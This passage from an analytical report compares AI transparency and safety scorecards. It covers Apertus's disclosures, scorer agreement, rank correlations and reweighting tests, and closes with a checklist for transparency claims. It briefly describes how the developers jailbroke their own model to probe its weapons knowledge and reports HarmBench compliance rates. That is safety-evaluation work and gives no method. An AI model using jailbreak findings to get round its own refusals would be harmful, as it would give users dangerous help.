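| Computing provider | Name whose hardware it was | The Alps system at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 1 | 0 |
| Energy | Give a figure and explain it | About 5 gigawatt-hours, with the assumptions | 1 | 0 |
| Risk evaluation | Test for most of the listed risks before release and publish numbers | Benchmark scores, plus spot tests described only in words | 0 or 1 | 1 |
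| External testing | Describe outsiders' tests of the model's risks | Only the team's own tests | 0 | Not itemised; 3 of 5 on risks |
| Risk thresholds | State what level of risk would delay release or require safeguards | None | 0 | 1 |
| Incident reporting | Publish a policy on disclosing security incidents | A public page for reporting bad outputs, but no such policy | 0 | Not itemised; 4 of 7 on monitoring |
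| Total | | | 6 or 7 | 2 to 4 |

Anthropic's six zeros follow from its published totals. It earned three of the 34 points on resources, all for how it acquired data, so it scored zero on the size and make-up of its data and on computing power.

Anthropic's point for risk thresholds follows by elimination. Five companies (Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) are known to lack the point, and only one of the other eight lacks it. If that one were Anthropic, OpenAI would have the point and Anthropic would not. But Wan and colleagues name only two indicators on which OpenAI has the point and Anthropic does not, and those concern bug bounties and data retention.

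Multiplying these totals by ten would not give a fair estimate of scores on the full index, because the ten indicators favour Apertus. Six of them concern data and computing power, compared with 29 of the 100 in the full index. On the other four, Anthropic has at least two points and Apertus at most one. A selection of mostly risk indicators would put Anthropic ahead.

Full documentation lets readers check the energy estimate or change its assumptions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume that each of 4,096 chips draws 560 watts for 90 days, which comes to about 5 gigawatt-hours. They also warn that the 6 million chip-hours they report for the main run exclude failures and downtime. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published enough about computing power for a reader to attempt the same calculation.

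### A point on which fair scorers could differ

A generous scorer would give Apertus the point for risk evaluation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues publish numerical results on several safety benchmarks. One, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests in eight categories, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime. The larger Apertus model complied in 31.9% of cases. Other benchmarks cover social bias, toxic language and harmful content in twelve languages.

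A strict scorer would start from the five risks that the team lists in an appendix for its own spot tests:

- disinformation in languages with little written material online
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- military tactics
- medical misinformation
- claims about private people

For these risks, the report gives only verdicts in words, such as "sufficiently mitigated", without the number of prompts or the share that produced a harmful answer. HarmBench partly covers weapons and misinformation but omits most of the list. The timing of the tests is also slightly unclear, because the team describes testing the "released" models but says it found nothing that would have justified delaying release.

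IBM earned this point in the FMTI without reporting any results specifically about weapons, which supports the generous reading. But the rule refers to the risks that a developer has listed, so a scorer who treated the appendix as that list could reasonably withhold the point.

### What Apertus's developers tested

Apertus only partly fits the idea that public projects document their data and code fully but say little about severe risks. Its developers said more about weapons than Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, none of which has published results of tests for dangerous abilities. Their test also made sense for a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so the team first jailbroke Apertus and then tested what it knew.

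The first test was whether the model could give useful instructions for making weapons from household materials. It produced fragments that might look credible to the public, but nothing more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. The second test was whether it could recognise procedures that experts consider dangerous. In every language tested, it gave generic safety warnings and didn't identify any procedure as useful for a weapon.

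These results are reassuring, but hard to check. The report does not say how many procedures the team tried or how a more capable model did on the same ones. The team says it must rely on training data that leaves the model unable to help. But the data filters it lists target toxic language, personal information and sites that opted out of crawling, not knowledge about weapons. The model may therefore lack this knowledge mostly because its ability is limited, and the team plans to increase that ability.

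The bigger gap is in how the developers document their release decision. They say they found no issue that would have "warranted the delay" of the release, but they don't say what kind of issue would have. Nobody outside the project checked that judgement before people could download the weights. Anthropic documents its release decisions better, even though it discloses far less about how it built its model.

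High openness doesn't imply good safety results, either. EuroLLM 22B complied with 8.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests, and ALLaM, a small Saudi model with state backing, with 7.0%. Apertus did worse than both, though better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 38.8%. Apertus's developers deliberately did not try to make it resist jailbreaks, arguing that whoever deploys the model must add safeguards. Mistral argues much the same about its own open models.

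The ratings can penalise precautions. According to the model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative requires users to share an email address and accept a usage policy before downloading the newer model. The Radboud method counts an API that requires registration as only partly open. A scorer who applied the same reasoning to weights would deduct half a point from Apertus because the Initiative keeps a record of who downloads it. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that safety can be a reason not to share something and does not treat the maximum score as the ideal.

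### Whether duties should grow with capability

The case for expecting less of Apertus is that its release may add little danger. Someone seeking help with a weapon can already download stronger models from other developers. If Apertus is worse than these at everything relevant, publishing its weights gives that person almost nothing new. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project lead Imanol Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Expensive trials with human participants would also use money that a university project could spend on better data or more languages.

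This argument works for biological weapons, where the danger depends on the best available model, but less well for abilities in which Apertus may be unusually strong. Apertus is one of the few models trained on over 1,800 languages, so it could be behind the frontier in English and still be among the best at writing propaganda in a language that larger companies ignore. The developers tested for this. Software for detecting AI-written text consistently identified the model's output in the languages tested, and in some languages human readers could recognise it by its mistakes. These results are good evidence for the first version, but a more fluent successor would need a new test.

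Apertus's distance from the frontier is also a weaker reason to expect less of it when the harms are ordinary. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, according to EPFL. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the model usually refused to confirm false medical claims, but less reliably in languages with less training data. They called for more systematic testing but did not consider the finding a reason to delay release. A health ministry serving speakers of those languages might reasonably disagree.

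Training compute is a crude way to decide when stricter duties should begin. The first Apertus used about two thirds of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) dates to July 24, added 2 trillion tokens of training to the 70B model, bringing the total to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula. Roughly 6 trillion more tokens would put the same model over the threshold, but it would still be far less capable than the strongest models. A threshold based on test results would track risk more closely, but every developer would have to run at least a basic test to learn whether a model exceeds it.

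It makes sense for the most demanding duties, such as trials with human participants or weeks of testing by outside experts, to grow with a model's capability. Less demanding duties should apply to any developer that releases a general-purpose model. One of these is stating what result would stop a release, which takes a page and is more useful before a project reaches the frontier than after. Apertus's documentation doesn't state this, which is a fault, though a much smaller one than the same omission would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

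The project can also run a basic test for dangerous knowledge. The model card for version 1.5 lists WMDP among its safety benchmarks and says a technical report will give detailed results. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the developers publish that score beside those of stronger open models, readers will have direct evidence on whether Apertus adds to the danger.

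## Testing whether a ranking can be trusted

Apertus scored higher than Anthropic on a set of ten FMTI indicators largely because of which ten were chosen. Published rankings depend on similar choices. Readers can often check how much those choices matter by recalculating the ranking with one company or topic left out.

### Agreement between scorers

The FMTI's two scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores in 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, this 89.4% agreement rate is the highest of the index's three editions, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024.

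Some agreement would occur by luck. The companies earned about 41% of the available points. Two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would both say yes to 17% of the items and no to 35%, so they would agree on 52%. The real scorers closed 78% of the distance between 52% and full agreement. Statisticians call this share Cohen's kappa, and most would consider 0.78 good. (The figure is approximate because it uses the final scores, not each scorer's first marks.)

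The scorers' 138 disagreements average about 10.6 per company. If a coin toss had settled each one, a company's total would typically have shifted by 1.6 points, and the gap between two companies by 2.3. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta is too small to show a difference, and OpenAI's three-point lead over DeepSeek is weak evidence of one. The 17-point gap between OpenAI and Mistral is far too large to come from scorers' disagreements.

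High agreement shows that the scorers applied their rules consistently, but not that the scores measure what they are said to measure. Two people who read the same file will both award a zero if the relevant page isn't in it. They can also agree when they apply a doubtful rule, such as one that gives Mistral three points because it forbids customers to test for vulnerabilities. In 2023 the scorers agreed on 85.2% of items, yet the index still missed what BLOOMZ's makers had disclosed about who owned their computers.

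SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute publish no comparable figure.

### Agreement between scorecards

If scorecards with different methods put companies in much the same order, the order probably reflects something about the companies. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close two orders are. For each company, take the difference between its two ranks (d) and square it. Then add up the squares and put the sum into this formula, where n is the number of companies:

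ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eight companies have both an FMTI score and a grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Company | FMTI rank | AI Safety Index rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
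| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108 ÷ 504, or 0.79. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would agree this well less than 2% of the time.

The rank correlation between the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and the AI Safety Index is 0.79 for all eight companies and 0.93 without DeepSeek, which accounts for half of the total squared difference in rank (9 of 18). DeepSeek's two ranks probably differ mainly because a third of its FMTI points are for resources such as training data and computing power, on which the AI Safety Index has no indicators. Leaving out the FMTI's 34 resource indicators raises the correlation for all eight companies to 0.88.

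The overall correlation is a weaker guide to national developers, because most of it comes from both scorecards placing the leading US labs above the rest. Among the other four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI), the correlation is exactly zero. Four companies are too few to prove anything, and correlations usually fall when scores are close together, but the AI Safety Index shows a similar pattern between its own editions. Rankings of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions also correlate at 0.79, so the index agrees with the FMTI about as well as with its own previous edition. The top three companies kept their places, but among the other five, which the Future of Life Institute had scored within 0.19 points of one another in December, the correlation is only 0.1.

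Some of that movement reflects real events, such as Meta's new safety framework. But Alibaba's and DeepSeek's places on either list aren't enough to show which company is safer.

The FMTI and SaferAI agree less. Both rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the six companies they both scored, but their rankings of the other four differ by two places each. The squared differences in rank add up to 16, which gives a ρ of 0.54. Two unrelated rankings of six companies would agree at least this closely about 15% of the time.

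Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar disagreement with other scorecards. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker of developers' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They argue that such assessments complement one another because they measure different things, and that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. This is a fair defence of each scorecard, but it also means that readers can't learn from any single one which company is safer.

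Of the three scorecards, only SaferAI's covers G42 and Naver, two of the developers a ministry may most want to check, so rank correlations can't help with either.

METR's comparison of frameworks is a rough substitute. METR checks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 framework has five and Cohere's has four. These counts support SaferAI's placing of G42 in the upper half and Naver near the bottom, but not G42's lead over Google DeepMind. The support for G42's placing is also weak, because METR and SaferAI both helped with the company's framework.

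### Changing the weights

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, but no one can prove that equal weights are right. The simplest way to test the ranking is to drop one dimension and average the other three. The table shows the results without risk governance.

| Company | All four dimensions | Rank | Without governance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 29.3% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 32.7% | 1 |
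| G42 | 24% | 3 | 19.7% | 5 |
| Meta | 21% | 4 | 23.3% | 3= |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 5 | 23.3% | 3= |
| Naver | 10% | 11 | 7.3% | 12 |
| Cohere | 8% | 12 | 8.0% | 11 |

G42 falls from third to fifth, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic. Dropping any of the other three dimensions instead leaves G42 third.

G42's rank can change if governance counts for less than a quarter of the total. With the other three dimensions still weighted equally, G42 overtakes Google DeepMind when governance makes up about 12% of the total, and Meta at about 14%. It then stays third until governance reaches about 81%, when it passes OpenAI. So G42's position doesn't depend on SaferAI's exact weights, though it does depend on treating written governance rules as a substantial part of a framework. This test doesn't change the weights SaferAI gives the criteria within each dimension.

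The FMTI has no explicit weights, but domains with more questions count for more. The next table shows the results with one domain left out at a time, again with ranges for Google.

| Company | All 100 indicators | Without resources (66) | Without use (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 43 | 20 |
| Google | 41 | 31–33 | 21–23 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 34 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta | 31 | 24 | 19 |
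| Alibaba | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| Mistral | 18 | 18 | 6 |

Removing the indicators on resources puts DeepSeek behind all four leading US labs, while removing those on use puts it ahead of all four. DeepSeek is therefore less transparent than the US labs about how it handles customers and incidents, but not about how it built its model. Mistral comes last of the seven in both cases, so the claim that it is less transparent than the US labs doesn't depend on which domain a reader cares about.

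### Comparing one year with another

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the results under a headline about declining transparency, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the finding. Wan and colleagues caution that the indicators, the companies and the reporting method also changed.

A change in which companies were scored explains a large part of the fall in the average. The four companies new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine returning companies averaged 49.2, so the newcomers alone lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points, about half of the total fall. The companies that left had also scored above the 2024 average.

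For eight of the nine returning companies, Wan and colleagues give the change in score:

- IBM +31
- Writer +16
- Amazon −2
- Anthropic −5
- Google −6
- OpenAI −14
- Meta −29
- Mistral −37

These eight changes average −5.75 points, a third of the 17-point headline figure. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. Of the eight, Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a score. The other six wrote reports in both years, and their average change was only −0.7 points. IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while the other four declined.

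Even a fall of 5.75 may not reflect a fall in transparency, because the questions changed too. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, and Stanford CRFM says it made several of the others stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a developer could earn a point for an incomplete description of its model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose that point. The new rule on information held by others, however, makes some points easier to earn.

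The clearest evidence of decline comes from comparing companies' answers to the same question:

- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta used to say how many chips it had trained on (16,000), but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

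Wan and colleagues present these as examples, not as an average for the nine unchanged indicators, which would be the best single measure. Some large companies disclose less than they used to. The size of the drop is uncertain, but it is probably well below 17 points.

None of this is evidence of a trend among national developers, because Mistral is the only one with scores in both years, and its flagship model, the way its score was obtained and most of the questions changed in between.

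The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time because 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from December 2025, but its reviewers can weigh those indicators differently each time.

### Whether two scorecards are independent

Agreement between two rankings is a better reason to trust them when their scorers used separate evidence. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their rankings of these five correlate at 0.90. But they share criteria and evidence on safety frameworks. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, the Index's reviewers might well have missed it too.

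Two further calculations suggest that this sharing didn't cause the agreement. Removing the frameworks domain from the AI Safety Index leaves the five companies in the same order, so the correlation is still 0.90. The FMTI, which doesn't use SaferAI's material, also correlates at 0.90 with the AI Safety Index on these five. The sharing is still a reason to treat the two results as not fully independent, especially on frameworks, where the reviewers' ranking of the five matches the overall ranking.

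All the scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. If a developer exaggerates its testing in a system card, several scorecards may contain the same exaggeration and appear to confirm one another.

### What sustainability ratings suggest

Investors have long faced a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, because agencies often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six leading agencies and found that 56% of the disagreement came from measurement (how agencies score the same topic), 38% from scope (which topics they include) and only 6% from weight (how much each topic counts).

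G42's steady third place suggests that weights matter little on the AI scorecards too. Scope probably matters more than it does for ESG ratings, because the AI scorecards aren't meant to measure the same thing. DeepSeek places differently on the FMTI and the AI Safety Index mostly because the two differ in scope.

Indices can also disagree because they measure different things. Mistral's apparent lack of a bug bounty earned it a point on the FMTI, which rewards disclosure, but counted against it on the AI Safety Index. Changing the weights can't resolve a disagreement like that, so a reader has to look up what each indicator rewards.

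Berg and colleagues also detected a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influences its scores on specific topics. The AI Safety Index seems most exposed to this, because its reviewers know which company's evidence they are reading and have wide discretion. Someone who distrusts xAI may judge its whistleblowing arrangements more harshly than Anthropic's. The FMTI's yes-or-no questions leave less room for such bias. The Future of Life Institute could test for the effect by showing some reviewers a policy with the company's name removed, although experts would recognise many of the documents.

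Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), writing about ESG ratings, oppose making every scorecard use the same method because this would fix an imperfect measure in place, make that measure easier for firms to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. They also find useful information in ESG scores despite the noise, especially in how the scores relate to stock returns. AI scorecards have no comparable outcome to test against. A good test would be whether low-scoring developers later have more security breaches or harmful releases, but there are few developers and many incidents never become public.

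### Raising a score by publishing more text

Companies' FMTI answers have become longer since 2023. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to their instructions that companies write out each answer in full instead of linking to a document. Length alone doesn't earn points. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it doesn't disclose the information, and Google did so on 30, sometimes with a detailed justification. Such explanations may be useful to readers, but they don't satisfy an indicator that requires a figure.

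SaferAI's ratings are easier to raise by writing alone, because they are based only on the text of the framework. Naver could go from 10% to 54%, well above Anthropic, by copying the best existing passage on every criterion, without running any new tests. SaferAI also publishes suggested improvements for each company on each criterion, which a legal department could use to revise the text. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

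SaferAI is still right to publish the suggestions, because a company that follows them makes promises it can be caught breaking. The danger is greatest in places without a law like California's, which punishes developers for ignoring their own frameworks.

Scorers can make an index harder to game, but this can also make its results harder to reproduce or compare. The AI Safety Index has no fixed weights, so a company can't calculate which document would raise its grade the most, but outsiders can't reproduce the index's grades either. The FMTI team removed some easy points by rewriting its questions, which also made its 2024 and 2025 scores hard to compare. A sensible compromise would be to keep perhaps 30 indicators fixed for several years, report their average separately and change the rest freely.

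The best sign that a longer document contains real disclosure is that some of its claims could turn out to be false. An expert could challenge IBM's estimate that a model cost $10 million, but a statement that a company "takes a comprehensive approach to risk" is too vague to challenge, however long the document is.

### A checklist for claims about transparency

A claim such as "developer X is less transparent than US labs" may have good evidence behind it or almost none. The checks below take a few minutes each, and their examples use the scores above.

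1. Find out which scorecard the claim relies on and what it measures. The FMTI measures disclosure. SaferAI's ratings measure the content of a written policy, so a low one doesn't show that a company is secretive.
2. Check that the scorecard covers X. G42 and TII have no FMTI score, which is different from a low score.
3. Look up the model or policy that the scorers assessed, and its date. X may have replaced it since.
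4. Ask which US labs the claim means. On the 2025 FMTI, the nine American companies average 43, the four leading labs 38, and xAI has 14.
5. Compare X with companies that reached their scores in the same way, either by writing their own reports or through desk research.
6. Look at the size of the gap. On the FMTI, treat a difference of less than about five points as a tie.
7. Leave out one domain at a time. If the order reverses, as it does for DeepSeek, the claim needs to say what X is less transparent about.
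8. Look for a second scorecard that covers X and gathered its own evidence. If there isn't one, treat the score as a single opinion.
9. If the claim is about a change over time, compare the same companies on the same questions.
10. Identify the documents or figures that X hasn't published, check whether the US labs in question publish them, and ask X for them.
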